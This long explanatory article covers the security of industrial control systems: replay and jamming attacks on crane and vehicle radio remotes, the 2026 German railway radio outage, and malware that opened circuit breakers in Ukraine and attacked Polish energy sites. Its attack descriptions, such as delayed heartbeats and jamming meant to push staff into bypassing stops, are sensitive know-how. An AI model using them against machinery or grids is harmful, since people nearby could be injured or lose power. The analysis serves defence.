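| Juuko | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Telecrane | Worked | Not tested | Worked | Not tested | Judged possible from the manual |
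| Hetronic | Worked | Not tested | Worked | Not tested | Not tested |
| Autec | Worked | Not tested | Worked | Not tested | Not applicable |
| Elca | Worked | Not tested | Worked | Not tested | Not tested |
| Circuit Design | Worked | Not tested | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Passcodes, staff cards and infrared fences

Some remotes transmit only after the operator enters a passcode. HBC-radiomatic, a German maker whose products were not among those tested, offers staff cards that unlock only the functions an operator has the skill to use. Both measures help keep an untrained colleague from picking up a remote and moving a crane.

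Passcodes protect the handset rather than the radio message. On the products that researchers examined, the start command carried no proof that anyone had entered a passcode, so an attacker with a separate transmitter can send that command without the handset.

Other products limit the distance at which a remote works, a feature called virtual fencing. Some receivers accept commands only while they receive regular radio heartbeats from the remote, but the team forged these heartbeats on Juuko's product. Others use infrared light, which an attacker would have to imitate as well as the radio signal. Andersson and colleagues had not verified whether anyone could forge the infrared signal. They recommend virtual fencing as a short-term measure because an attacker would have to be on site or know when the genuine remote was active. HBC-radiomatic's manual describes an infrared link that the operator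 needs to activate the radio system. If the link is used only for activation, it doesn't protect later commands.

### Fixes and old units

Four of the seven makers issued new firmware. Saga had a fix available through its distributors by October 2018, and so did Telecrane, according to ICS-CERT's *Telecrane F25 Series*. CISA's *Hetronic Nova-M* reports that Hetronic offered its update for free in January 2019. That was about eight months after the company was first told of the problem, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Hetronic Nova-M Replay Attack Vulnerability* (2019). Juuko's fix appeared in CISA's *SHUN HU Technology JUUKO Industrial Radio Remote Control* in October 2020. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *1 Advisory Published* (2020), there was no indication that the researchers had been able to check whether Juuko's fix worked.

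The other three makers offered no fix for the products tested. Autec and Elca no longer supported theirs, and Circuit Design said its product had been built to specification.

The advisories do not explain how the new firmware rejects recorded commands, so buyers cannot tell from them whether a maker added a proper authentication code or only a counter. For Saga's and Juuko's products, CISA also advises users to keep the equipment in a physically secure area. This may prevent someone from connecting a cable, but it does little against a transmitter across the road.

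Even a good fix may take years to reach the machines. Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers* mentions remotes that had been in service for more than 15 years. To update a receiver, a technician typically has to climb to the top of the machine, open the housing and connect a cable while the machine stands idle. Some older hardware may also be unable to do the calculations that a secret key requires. Gogela's *Industrial Radio Controllers* (2019) adds that some sectors require certification, which may delay changes further. A company with a working crane and no known attacks also has little reason to update it quickly.

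Similar flaws still appear in other equipment. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34021* (June 2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes an alarm controller for safes that accepts replayed messages over a cable. An attacker with access to the cable can record the message that ends an alarm and keep resending it to keep the safe's alarm silent.

European law now puts more responsibility on makers. HBC-radiomatic acknowledges in *Cyber security in industrial radio remote control systems* (2025) that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to its remotes and requires manufacturers to provide security support during a product's lifecycle. Longer support could help in cases like Autec's and Elca's, where the maker had stopped issuing updates, but a technician would still have to install each update on the crane.

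## What happens when a wireless emergency stop is jammed?

Authentication can protect a crane from forged commands, but it cannot get a genuine one through a jammed radio link. If the link is jammed when the operator presses the stop button, whether the crane stops depends on how it was designed to respond to a lost signal.

### Stopping on a message or on silence

A machine that runs until a stop message arrives can cope with ordinary radio noise, because the remote can repeat the message. If noise destroys one message in a hundred at random, ten repeats will almost never all fail, but a jammer can block all ten. A vehicle moving at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second would travel 90 metres during a minute of jamming, even if its operator kept pressing the stop button.

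If the vehicle instead needs a heartbeat signal to keep running, the same jamming stops it when no valid heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout.

Machinery standards favour this second design. IEC (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the electrical equipment of machines (IEC 60204-1), covers cableless control in clause 9.2.4 and refers designers to a specialised standard, IEC 62745. The current edition of IEC 62745 is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017). A draft of the next edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), distinguishes an "active stop", caused by a stop signal from the remote, from a "passive stop", caused by the absence of a valid signal, for example because of interference, a failed battery or a remote that is out of range. The draft, which the committee may still change, requires every safety-related remote control system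 to have an automatic stop. It also requires a remote to stop transmitting when it detects a fault in itself that could disable a safety function, so that the loss of signal stops the machine.

The draft also requires that the machine not resume any hazardous movement by itself when the link returns. The receiver must first get a "neutral" message, one that contains no command to move, and the operator must then do something deliberate, such as releasing a lever and pressing it again. Without this rule, a machine could lurch forward as soon as the interference ended if someone was still holding the lever.

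A system with a heartbeat still needs a stop message, because the message takes effect at once when the link works, whereas the machine detects a missing heartbeat only after the full timeout.

### How far the machine travels

Suppose a driverless vehicle moves at 1.5 metres per second and has a timeout of 0.5 seconds. Its controller and brakes take another 0.1 seconds to react, and it then slows by 1 metre per second every second. A jammer cuts the link just after a heartbeat arrives.

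The vehicle continues at full speed for 0.6 seconds and covers 0.9 metres. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 1.5² ÷ 2 = 1.125 metres. The vehicle therefore travels a total of about 2.0 metres after the last heartbeat. A stop message that got through would have stopped it in about 1.3 metres, because it would not have had to wait for the timeout.

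The calculation assumes that the brakes work throughout. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the British edition of IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 immediately removes power from the machine's motors and other actuators, which the standard calls an uncontrolled stop. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes and removes it afterwards. Category 2 also brakes under control but leaves the power on. A vehicle that coasts after losing power may go much further than two metres.

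People must therefore stay more than two metres from the vehicle's path, or the designer must shorten the timeout, which makes false stops more likely.

### How often it stops for no reason

Suppose the remote sends 20 heartbeats a second, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being lost. The chance that any particular three in a row are all lost is 0.01³, or one in a million. If *p* is the chance of losing one heartbeat and the machine stops after *n* misses in a row, the remote sends on average about 1 ÷ (*pⁿ*(1 − *p*)) heartbeats before a false stop. That is about 1.01 million heartbeats, or 14 hours, if the machine stops after three misses, and about 10 billion, or 16 years, if it stops after five.

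Waiting for five misses instead of three adds only a tenth of a second to the timeout and 15 centimetres to the distance travelled. Whether the longer wait is worthwhile depends heavily on the quality of the link. IEC's draft suggests one wrong bit in a thousand as a typical estimate for a radio channel disturbed by noise and interference. If a heartbeat is 100 bits long and the receiver discards any that contain an error, the link loses about 9.5 percent of them. The results for the same vehicle are as follows.

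| Misses in a row that stop the machine | Timeout | Distance travelled | False stops at 1% loss | False stops at 9.5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 s | 1.5 m | One in 14 hours | One a minute |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.65 m | One in 16 years | One in 2 hours |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 2.0 m | One in 160 billion years | One in 29 years |

A figure of 160 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe, is a sign that the model does not describe real radio links. It assumes that losses are independent, but interference usually comes in bursts. If a lorry parks between the remote and the receiver, or a nearby machine switches on, every heartbeat can be lost until the lorry moves or the machine switches off.

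Suppose the link is perfect except for one burst of interference lasting 0.3 seconds every hour. The burst destroys six of the 72,000 heartbeats sent in that hour, so the average loss is less than a hundredth of the 1 percent assumed above. If those losses were independent, a machine that stops after three misses would have one false stop in about 2,700 years. Because the six losses are consecutive, it has one every hour, and so does a machine that stops after five misses. The false-stop rate depends on how often the link is interrupted for longer than the timeout. An engineer has to measure this on site, because it can't be calculated from the average loss rate.

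In deliberate jamming, the attacker chooses when a burst starts and can make it last longer than any timeout, so the attacker controls the false-stop rate. Tuning the timeout reduces accidental stops but doesn't prevent those caused by a jammer.

### Why the heartbeat needs its own protection

Some wireless emergency stops halt the machine when the remote's signal is lost, so that jamming causes an unnecessary stop rather than a missed one. This works only if an attacker cannot supply a substitute signal that the machine accepts. Suppose an attacker records the "keep running" signal from a driverless vehicle's remote, then replays it while jamming the genuine signal. If the operator presses stop, or drops the remote and breaks it, the vehicle keeps moving because it still receives the replayed signal.

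The IEC draft's definition of a "valid signal" allows this, because a message only has to pass the receiver's error check and contain the right address. The forged heartbeats on Juuko's crane remotes showed that these two checks give little protection. The draft does add a cybersecurity clause, which is not listed in the contents of the 2017 IEC edition, and an annex that grades products by their protection against jamming and against recording and replay.

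The effect of a fake heartbeat depends on the machine. On a crane whose hoist moves only while the operator holds a button, neutral messages maintain the link but do not move the hook, so the attacker would also have to forge movement commands. A conveyor or driverless vehicle that runs continuously after a single start command is more vulnerable, because the fake heartbeat alone may be enough to keep it moving.

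An authentication code on each heartbeat prevents forgery, and a counter prevents simple replay, but neither guarantees that the heartbeat is recent. Suppose an attacker controls the path between remote and vehicle and delivers every heartbeat late. The attacker starts with a delay of 0.4 seconds, which is below the timeout, so the vehicle keeps running. The attacker then lengthens the delay by 0.4 seconds at a time. After ten steps, the vehicle is acting on heartbeats four seconds old. It accepts them because each has a valid code and a higher number than the one before. When the operator lets go, the vehicle will travel six metres further than it should.

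The vehicle therefore has to check the age of each heartbeat, using a time stamp or a one-time number that expires. Each heartbeat is then a temporary permission, an arrangement that would also suit software.

Authentication is also less risky for heartbeats than for stop messages. An expired key would make the receiver ignore a genuine stop message. If the receiver rejects heartbeats for the same reason, the machine halts, which is inconvenient, but someone notices at once.

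### The night Germany's trains lost their radio

On 23 June 2026, the loss of a shared radio link halted trains throughout Germany, with no attacker involved. German train drivers and control centres communicate over GSM-R, a railway version of second-generation mobile phone technology. If all communication fails, the rules require an orderly halt, in which staff hold passenger trains at suitable platforms instead of stopping them wherever they are. Loss of communication therefore served as a stop signal, although people rather than a timer carried out the stop.

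Deutsche Bahn, the state railway, explained the failure three days later, according to dpa-AFX's *Bahn erklärt Ursache für bundesweiten Zugstillstand* (2026). During planned maintenance, workers replaced a switch, a component that distributes data in the network. A software error followed but produced no fault message, so the network did not change over to its backup. Staff had to rule out a cyberattack before making the change by hand. The radio worked again at about 00:30, around two hours after it failed.

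The transport ministry of Baden-Württemberg gave a similar account in August, replying to questions from a Green legislator, Nüssle (2026), in *Bundesweite Einstellung des Schienenverkehrs durch eine GSM-R-Störung*. The ministry, which had asked the railway's infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, for a statement, says that staff switched to the backup after about 90 minutes. In Deutschlandfunk's *Funkstörung bei der Bahn*, DB InfraGO's head, Philipp Nagl, says that finding the fault took 90 minutes and that the first trains left 30 minutes later. Neither the ministry nor Nagl says how much of that time was spent ruling out an attack.

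The sources disagree about when the failure began. The ministry gives 21:30, but SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) gives 22:30. The later time fits better because it is 90 minutes before midnight, when the ministry says traffic began to resume. AP's *Trains across Germany halted for hours by communication system outage* (2026) reports that the railway said the problem was solved shortly before 01:00, nearly two and a half hours after first reporting it. The German broadcaster DW reported no evidence of sabotage.

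The halt worked as a safety measure, and the ministry knows of no harm to passengers or staff, but it was disruptive. In the railway's south-west region alone, it delayed 476 local and regional passenger trains by an average of 29 minutes and 137 freight trains by an average of 100 minutes. Freight was disrupted more because it runs mainly at night, and a freight operators' association told Deutschlandfunk that about half of all freight trains were still stopped the next morning. Restarting was slow, partly because so many trains setting off together need an enormous amount of electricity.

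The network had two backups, a twin system and a connection through public mobile networks, and Deutsche Bahn says both were working properly. *Ist die Bahnfunkinfrastruktur in Deutschland stabil?*, an analysis from VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, attributes the failure to a changeover signal that never came. The railway had designed its trains to stop when they lost the radio signal, but its backup apparently needed a message to start. Without that message it stayed idle, just as an emergency stop that depends on receiving a stop message does nothing when jammed. A backup that took over whenever the main system's heartbeat disappeared would not have needed the faulty system to report its own fault.

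VDE also blames the network's centralised structure, in which a fault in a core component can spread across the country. An attacker who disabled such a component could stop every train on the network without transmitting anything, whereas a jammer beside the track can only affect trains within its range.

### The cost of stopping too often

Most machines should stop by default when they lose the wireless link, but each false stop takes up staff time and reduces trust. The vehicle with the three-miss timeout has one false stop every 14 hours, so in a warehouse with 20 such vehicles, one stops for no reason about every 42 minutes. If each stop takes five minutes to check and reset, staff spend nearly two hours of a 16-hour working day on false stops, and they learn that a halted vehicle almost never means danger.

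The easiest way to prevent these stops is to lengthen the timeout. With a five-second timeout, ordinary interference would rarely stop a vehicle, but a vehicle would travel nearly nine metres after losing its link. Someone could also bypass the receiver's stop output, which removes the passive stop altogether. Nothing seems wrong after either change, because the vehicles run with fewer interruptions.

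An attacker who wanted a stop command to be missed could exploit this by jamming a site for a few seconds at a time over several weeks, so that it looked like bad reception, and waiting for frustrated staff to disable the protection. This scenario is hypothetical, but the attacker would not need to know the message format, and people with legitimate access would take the most damaging step.

Standards try to limit such changes. BSI's text requires a key, access code or tool to prevent unauthorised changes to a controller's memory. It allows operators to suspend safeguards for setting up or maintenance on four conditions. All other operating modes must be disabled. The dangerous parts may move only while someone holds a control from a place where they can see those parts, and only at reduced risk, for example at lower speed or force. It must also be impossible to set off a dangerous function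 by acting on the machine's sensors. Bridging a stop output with a wire meets none of these conditions. If the machine cannot meet all four, other measures must make the area safe.

An emergency stop can itself be dangerous on some machines. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load if the stop also cuts power to the magnet, so it needs a stop that halts the movement but keeps the magnet on. BSI's text makes a comparable exception for certain electrical faults. If cutting off a control circuit would increase the risk, the equipment may sound an alarm and show a warning light instead, and the instructions must explain how the user should respond. Applying this exception to a lost radio link would mean warning people and letting the machine finish a critical movement. But a jammer could then disable the operator's stop button during that movement, so the exception is defensible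 only where stopping is clearly worse.

### Local fallbacks, lower speed and a second link

The simplest remedy for a jammed remote is a stop that doesn't use radio. Under the IEC draft, an emergency stop on a remote must not be the machine's only one. A wired button on the machine still works during jamming, but someone has to be close enough to reach it, and remotes are often used to keep people away from the machine.

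A local fallback can also keep a system running. During the German outage, railways in Baden-Württemberg with their own radio systems largely maintained service on the sections those systems covered, according to the ministry's reply to Nüssle. But one of them, the Albtal-Verkehrs-Gesellschaft, still had 45 train journeys disrupted because its trains also use the national tracks.

A long silence is less dangerous when the vehicle is moving slowly. At half speed, the vehicle in the example would travel about 0.7 metres after its last heartbeat instead of 2.0. Alternatively, it could keep the two-metre limit and wait 2.2 seconds before stopping, long enough for many short bursts of jamming to end. A designer could combine the two, so that the vehicle slows down when the link deteriorates and stops only if the silence continues. A jammer could still keep the whole fleet slow, but that would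 cost the owner less than a standstill and give staff less reason to bypass the system.

A second link, perhaps infrared or a different radio band, forces a jammer to block both. The designer must choose what happens when only one heartbeat arrives. If either heartbeat is enough to keep the machine running, false stops become rare, but a forger needs to defeat only the weaker link to hold off a stop. If the machine needs both, forgery becomes harder but jamming becomes easier, since blocking one link halts the machine. Under either rule, a genuine stop message on either link should halt the machine. Accepting either heartbeat is reasonable when both links have strong authentication, but a poor choice if the second link is an old radio with only a checksum.

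The second link should also be in constant use. BSI's text distinguishes backups that run all the time from those that take over only after a failure, and requires measures to ensure that the latter are available when needed. Germany's backups were available, but nothing activated them. Baden-Württemberg's government now wants separately supplied networks and wider use of public mobile networks as a reserve. VDE cautions that public networks lack functions the railway needs and do not provide backup coverage of every line. Even complete coverage would not have helped on 23 June unless the railway had also fixed the changeover. Deutsche Bahn's immediate measures were narrower, according to dpa-AFX. It stopped replacing these components until it and the manufacturer had corrected the fault, and limited maintenance to between midnight and 04:00 and to whichever system was not in use.

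## How did malware open circuit breakers on Ukraine's grid?

Power companies send most of their stop signals over private networks, which an outsider with a radio transmitter cannot reach. Attackers have still cut off electricity in Ukraine at least three times, in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022, by getting into those networks and making substations carry out commands that no operator had given. In December 2025, an attack in Poland damaged the devices that carry such commands and halted a steam turbine.

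### What a breaker does

A circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt the current in a power line or transformer. If a tree falls on a line and causes a short circuit, the current can rise to many times its normal level and destroy equipment. A protective relay, a small computer that monitors the current, detects the short circuit and opens the breaker. One type, the distance relay, protects transmission lines roughly 10 to 300 miles long, according to PNNL, a US national laboratory.

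A breaker opens the same way whether an operator is isolating a line for repairs or an attacker sends the command. If the line is healthy, the trip is a false stop, and customers who depend on that line lose power. Grids usually have more than one route to a city, so a single false trip rarely causes a blackout. To cause one, an attacker has to open many breakers and keep them open.

### Why a substation carries out the order

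A grid company's control room runs software that collects measurements from substations and sends commands back. At each substation, a computer called a remote terminal unit receives the commands and passes them on to the devices that operate the breakers. The messages follow published protocols. IEC 101 and its successor IEC 104 link control rooms to substations, and IEC 61850 links devices inside a substation.

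These systems date back decades and have almost no security measures, according to ESET (2017), a Slovak antivirus company. Grid companies relied on private lines, often leased from telecommunications providers, to keep outsiders away. If a terminal unit receives an order to open breaker 12, it checks that the order is correctly formatted and that it controls a breaker 12, then opens the breaker. Nothing in the order proves that the control room sent it, so any computer that can reach the unit can give it orders.

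Some devices require two messages, one to select the breaker and another to operate it. This protects against an operator's slip or a garbled message, but an attacker can send both messages.

### Kyiv, December 2016

The first attack, in December 2015, needed no specialised malware to operate the breakers. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attackers opened them using the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies, and the attack involved about 53 substations. They also altered the software of devices that connect substations to the control room, which hampered recovery. The outages lasted up to six hours, according to SecurityWeek.

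On 17 December 2016, malware did the same automatically at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The blackout affected a fifth of the city and lasted about an hour. Lecture notes from LMU Munich (2026) put the lost load at about 200 megawatts. ESET named the malware Industroyer and at first said only that it was "most probably" involved. Dragos, an American industrial security company, calls it CrashOverride, and its *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017) confirms that the attackers used it in Kyiv.

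Industroyer had separate modules for the three grid protocols and for OPC, a standard that lets industrial programs exchange data. Salazar, Castro and colleagues, in *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, ran the modules against a simulated grid to see what each one did. Some read their targets from a file, while others searched for them. Most then shut down the genuine control program or occupied its connection, so operators could not use that computer to counter the attack. Finally, they connected to the substation equipment and sent commands to the breakers.

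Some modules indefinitely repeated the command to open. Electronic Design's *Dragos issues report on power-grid malware* explains that this kept breakers open even if operators tried to close them, much as a repeated stop command keeps a crane from restarting. Another component erased files, including those that define how a substation's devices work together. Without these files, staff may have to reconnect the power by hand at the substation.

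Utility Dive reported Dragos's warning that attackers could immediately reuse the malware in Europe and parts of the Middle East and Asia because it was "not unique to any particular vendor". Salazar and colleagues' experiments suggest that this was too broad. When they tried the IEC 61850 module on real Siemens and ABB devices, it failed to move the breakers controlled by the Siemens devices but operated an ABB device that was in testing mode. They conclude that the attackers had tailored the module to ABB equipment, either in the attackers' own laboratory or because they knew that a device at the target substation had been left in testing mode. The OPC module also searched for names associated with ABB devices. Dragos's warning fits the IEC 101 and IEC 104 modules better, although an attacker would still need to know the addresses of the target's breakers.

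Dragos was more cautious about how much damage the malware could do, saying in a post accompanying its report that outages could last hours or days, but not weeks or months, because grid operators regularly practise restoring power after storms.

### Was the blackout only the first step?

Industroyer also contained a tool that exploited a known flaw in a Siemens protective relay to disable it. Attackers do not need this tool to cause a blackout, since the other modules can open the breakers. In *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, called the direct effects in Kyiv "rather unimpressive" given what the malware could do. He later proposed that the attackers had wanted to do much more than cut power for an hour.

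In Slowik's reconstruction, the attackers meant to open the breakers and erase files first, so operators would lose both power and their view of the substation. They would then disable the relay. Staff under pressure to restore electricity would close the breakers by hand, without knowing that the protection was gone. If the current then rose dangerously, nothing would trip the breaker, and the surge would damage a line or transformer. Slowik told WIRED, in a report reprinted by the Information Professionals Association as *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, that the attackers were "trying to create conditions that would cause physical damage". Some investigators suspect that the Triton attackers also planned to disable protection at a chemical plant before causing harm.

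According to Dragos, the relay attack failed as implemented, so this last step never took place. The attackers' purpose is therefore an inference, which Dragos calls only their "most-likely intention". The order of the steps and the choice of a protective device support Slowik's reading. But relays also send information to operators, so the attackers may have wanted only to slow recovery. Even with the relay disabled, damage would have occurred only if a dangerous current had followed reconnection and no other protection had reacted in time.

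Another ambiguous clue is that the IEC 61850 module rapidly switched each breaker back and forth 36 times. Salazar and colleagues think this may have been meant to damage the breaker or connected equipment. Leaving the breaker open would have been enough to cause a blackout.

### April 2022: a narrower version

On 8 April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian operators discovered a new version, Industroyer2. This single program used only IEC 104 and had its targets written into the code. Salazar and colleagues found commands for 68 breakers at what were presumably three substations: 16 at the first, 8 at the second and 44 at the third. The attackers must have known the network in detail, and had to rebuild the program to change a target.

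Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, handled the attack with ESET's help, according to Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers incapacitated Ukrainian power grid amid missile strike*. Industroyer2 apparently caused no outage, since Salazar and colleagues describe the original Industroyer as the only malware known to have caused a blackout.

The original Industroyer ignored replies from the equipment and skipped steps that a genuine control room would follow, so software that watched for protocol violations could detect it. Industroyer2 was harder to detect because it followed the protocol closely and sent its IEC 104 commands about ten times more slowly. To catch it, a monitoring system would have to check whether the commands made sense, for example whether a company would want to switch dozens of breakers at three substations at once. Such a rule could raise false alarms during maintenance,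 when operators have good reason to disconnect parts of the grid. If it blocked commands instead of only reporting them, it could also delay an urgent disconnection.

### October 2022: orders from the real control software

Six months later, attackers cut off power without using grid malware of their own. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) describe the attack for Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*. They attribute it to Sandworm, a hacking group that works for Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU.

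The attackers had entered the power company's office network by June 2022. They later gained access to the computer that hosted MicroSCADA, the company's substation control software, and may have had that access for up to three months. On 10 October they inserted a virtual disc that ran automatically and used one of MicroSCADA's own tools to execute a list of commands. An unplanned outage followed, during missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Two days later, the attackers erased data on the company's office computers.

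Proska and colleagues could not recover the list, but they think it probably contained commands to open breakers. MicroSCADA would have sent these to the substations over IEC 101 or IEC 104, as it would any command from an operator.

Authentication between the control room and the substations would not have prevented this. If the control server added an authentication code and a counter to every command, a substation would reject "open breaker 12" from any other computer. But an attacker who enters the order on the control server does not need to see the key, because the server itself adds the correct code and the next counter value. The substation then receives an authentic, fresh message containing an order that no operator gave.

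John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, questioned in Dark Reading's *Sandworm Cyberattackers Down Ukrainian Power Grid During Missile Strikes* whether companies could defend against such an attack. His colleagues' findings are somewhat encouraging, because the company attacked was running an outdated version of MicroSCADA that left the command interface open by default. Versions released since 2014 keep it closed unless someone enables it. Proska and colleagues recommend updating the software, requiring users to log in, limiting what each user can do and separating the control computers from the office network.

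A login helps less once an attacker controls the computer where the operator logs in. A stronger check would sit outside the control server. For example, a second person could approve large disconnections on a separate computer, or the substation could limit how many breakers remote commands can open within a minute. Protective relays should be exempt from any such limit because they need to open breakers quickly during a short circuit.

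### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes mainly an attack on equipment rather than forged breaker commands. At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted software onto the remote terminal units, which made them restart endlessly. At others, they deleted the units' files. In two cases, they also disabled protective relays.

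The farms kept generating electricity, but the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. The companies therefore couldn't send a farm a command to disconnect, much as a crane operator can't send a stop command when the remote is jammed. The loss of two relays was potentially more dangerous, because if a fault had occurred where a disabled relay was the only protection, the breaker would have stayed closed.

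CERT Polska found that the attacks did not affect the stability of the national grid, and calculated that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have threatened it. At the large plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked the attackers' attempt to erase the company's data. The Record reported that a senior minister nevertheless said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The attackers had deep access to the plant's computers, but the technical report does not describe an attempt to cut off power.

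In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed a second attack that morning on a heat and power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. The attackers put several of the plant's industrial controllers into stop mode and set a password that prevented staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers and restored their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

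The password prevented the plant's own staff from releasing an otherwise ordinary false stop. Backups mattered more here than any ability to detect the intruders, who were still in the network when the recovery began. The company first assumed that contractors working at the plant that day had made a mistake. It reported the shutdown only for information, but CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. Wiping the controllers during the fast recovery had also deleted their logs, destroying some of the evidence.

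The attackers reached this plant through a wind farm. The distribution company ran a private mobile data network with devices at both sites, and the network's settings let any device connect to any other. The company required a serial link for commands to the wind farm, partly to keep an intruder there from reaching its own systems. But it set no rules for the router's administration page, which gave the attackers a way onto the mobile network. They then found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its factory password.

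Analysts disagree about who attacked the farms and the larger plant. CERT Polska pointed to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while ESET and Dragos pointed to Sandworm, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Record reports a formal attribution to the FSB in July 2026. CERT Polska does not name a culprit in its report on the second plant.

### What IEC 62351 adds, and why operators delay

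IEC 62351, a family of international standards, adds security to the grid's existing protocols. It lets a control room and a substation prove their identities with digital certificates and encrypt the connection between them. It also adds authentication to individual commands and to messages between devices inside a substation, and covers how to manage keys and users' permissions.

The following table assumes that a company had used such authentication on its control links.

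| Attack | How the attackers gave the orders | Would authentication have blocked them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Through the operators' own control systems | No |
| Kyiv, 2016 | With malware that made its own connections to substation equipment | Possibly, if the malware could not use a valid key |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | With similar malware | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Through the company's own control software | No |
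| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | By logging in to the devices, often with factory passwords | No, because they used maintenance access |
| Second Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Through a hijacked controller on the plant's network | Possibly, if the other controllers had required a key that it lacked |

Whether malware on a control computer can copy a key depends on where the key is stored. If the key is on the computer's disk, the malware may be able to copy it, or use it without copying it. A separate security chip can prevent copying, but it will still authenticate whatever orders the computer gives it.

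Many substations still run without these protections, partly because they can add too much delay. A trip message between devices in a substation may have only a few thousandths of a second to arrive, and many relays took too long to calculate the digital signatures in the first version of the standard. Later versions allow faster authentication codes based on shared keys. Speed was always a weaker reason to leave commands from a control room unprotected, because a delay of a tenth of a second rarely matters there.

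Keys and old equipment are harder problems. A company may have thousands of devices from different manufacturers, some of them decades old and too slow for cryptography. Someone has to renew each device's key, and an expired key can block a genuine command, as it can on a railway. Operators who have never had an intruder may reasonably fear a blocked command more than a forged one. Authenticating commands also doesn't prevent a compromised sensor from sending false measurements. *Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* (Mishchenko, Oleinikova and Erdődi, 2026) describes tests of this threat on industrial equipment.

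Some of the terminal units at the Polish farms could check the digital signature on new software before installing it, but the check was off by default and nobody had turned it on. Turning it on might not have kept the attackers out, because they could have bypassed it through a flaw that the manufacturer fixed only in a later version. Changing the factory passwords would have cost far less than introducing IEC 62351, and at several of the farms it would have blocked the route the attackers took.

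## Why do safety ratings say little about deliberate attack?

Protective relays, safety controllers and emergency stop circuits often carry a certified rating of how rarely they should fail by accident. The rating is calculated on the assumption that nobody is trying to make the equipment fail.

### How engineers calculate a rating

IEC 61508 and its version for process plants, IEC 61511, give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. They treat random hardware failures differently from systematic faults, which are mistakes in design or software. Engineers can estimate how often hardware fails at random from experience with many similar parts. Systematic faults have no comparable rate because every copy of the product contains them from the start. The standards prescribe working methods against these faults, such as reviews, tests and documentation, which become stricter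 as the level rises.

The calculation therefore covers only hardware failures. For a function that faces a real demand less than once a year, it gives an average probability of failure on demand. A SIL 1 function may fail on between one in a hundred and one in ten demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the range for SIL 2 is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

Suppose a pressure shutdown develops dangerous, unnoticed faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the probability that it has failed is close to zero. Just before the next test, it is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760, or about 0.0088. The average is half that, 0.0044, which is within the SIL 2 range.

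If the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 a year, or about one every 2,300 years. Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the rise in pressure and the failure of the shutdown are independent.

### An attacker who causes both events

According to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, an intruder can upset this analysis by creating a new hazard, making a known hazard more frequent, or blocking the safety function. Its example is a reactor that heats up as its contents react. The intruder could let in more of the reacting chemicals and block the temperature signal that should shut off the flow.

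Suppose the chance of a successful attack on the pressure system is one in a thousand per year. The added risk depends on what the attacker can reach.

| Cause | Expected accidents per year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental faults and demands only | 0.00044 | 2,300 years |
| Attacker causes one dangerous rise in pressure | 0.0000044 more | 230,000 years |
| Attacker disables the shutdown until the next yearly test | 0.00005 more | 20,000 years |
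| Attacker does both at once | 0.001 more | 1,000 years |

If the attacker only raises the pressure, the shutdown still works in more than 99 percent of cases. If the attacker only disables the shutdown, it is out of action for six months on average, and harm follows only if the pressure rises in that time. If the attacker does both, the probability of failure on demand is 1, so every successful attack causes an accident. These combined attacks alone add more than twice the risk from all accidental causes.

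Better hardware hardly reduces this risk. If the company bought a shutdown system that failed a tenth as often, accidental harm would fall by 90 percent, but total harm, including harm from attacks, would fall by only about 27 percent. Keeping the attacker out of one of the two systems would help far more. Many plants make this harder by connecting both systems to the same network or maintenance computer.

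An attacker also makes systematic faults more dangerous. A software fault might appear for only one of about four billion possible inputs. If the controller receives one random input per second, the fault will appear about once in 136 years, so testing will probably miss it. An attacker who has studied the program can send that input on the first attempt.

### Why a second channel may share the flaw

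Suppose the plant adds a second, identical shutdown channel, and either one can stop the process. After *t* hours, the probability that each has failed is 10⁻⁶ × *t*. If the failures are independent, the probability that both have failed is the square of that. Averaged over the year, that probability is 0.0088² ÷ 3, or about 0.000026, which is roughly 170 times lower than for a single channel.

Real channels are not fully independent, because heat, a bad batch of parts or a technician's repeated mistake can disable both. Engineers often model these common-cause failures as a percentage of all failures. If 5 percent of failures affect both channels, they add 0.05 × 0.0044 = 0.00022 to the chance that both fail, and the pair is only about 18 times less likely to fail than one channel.

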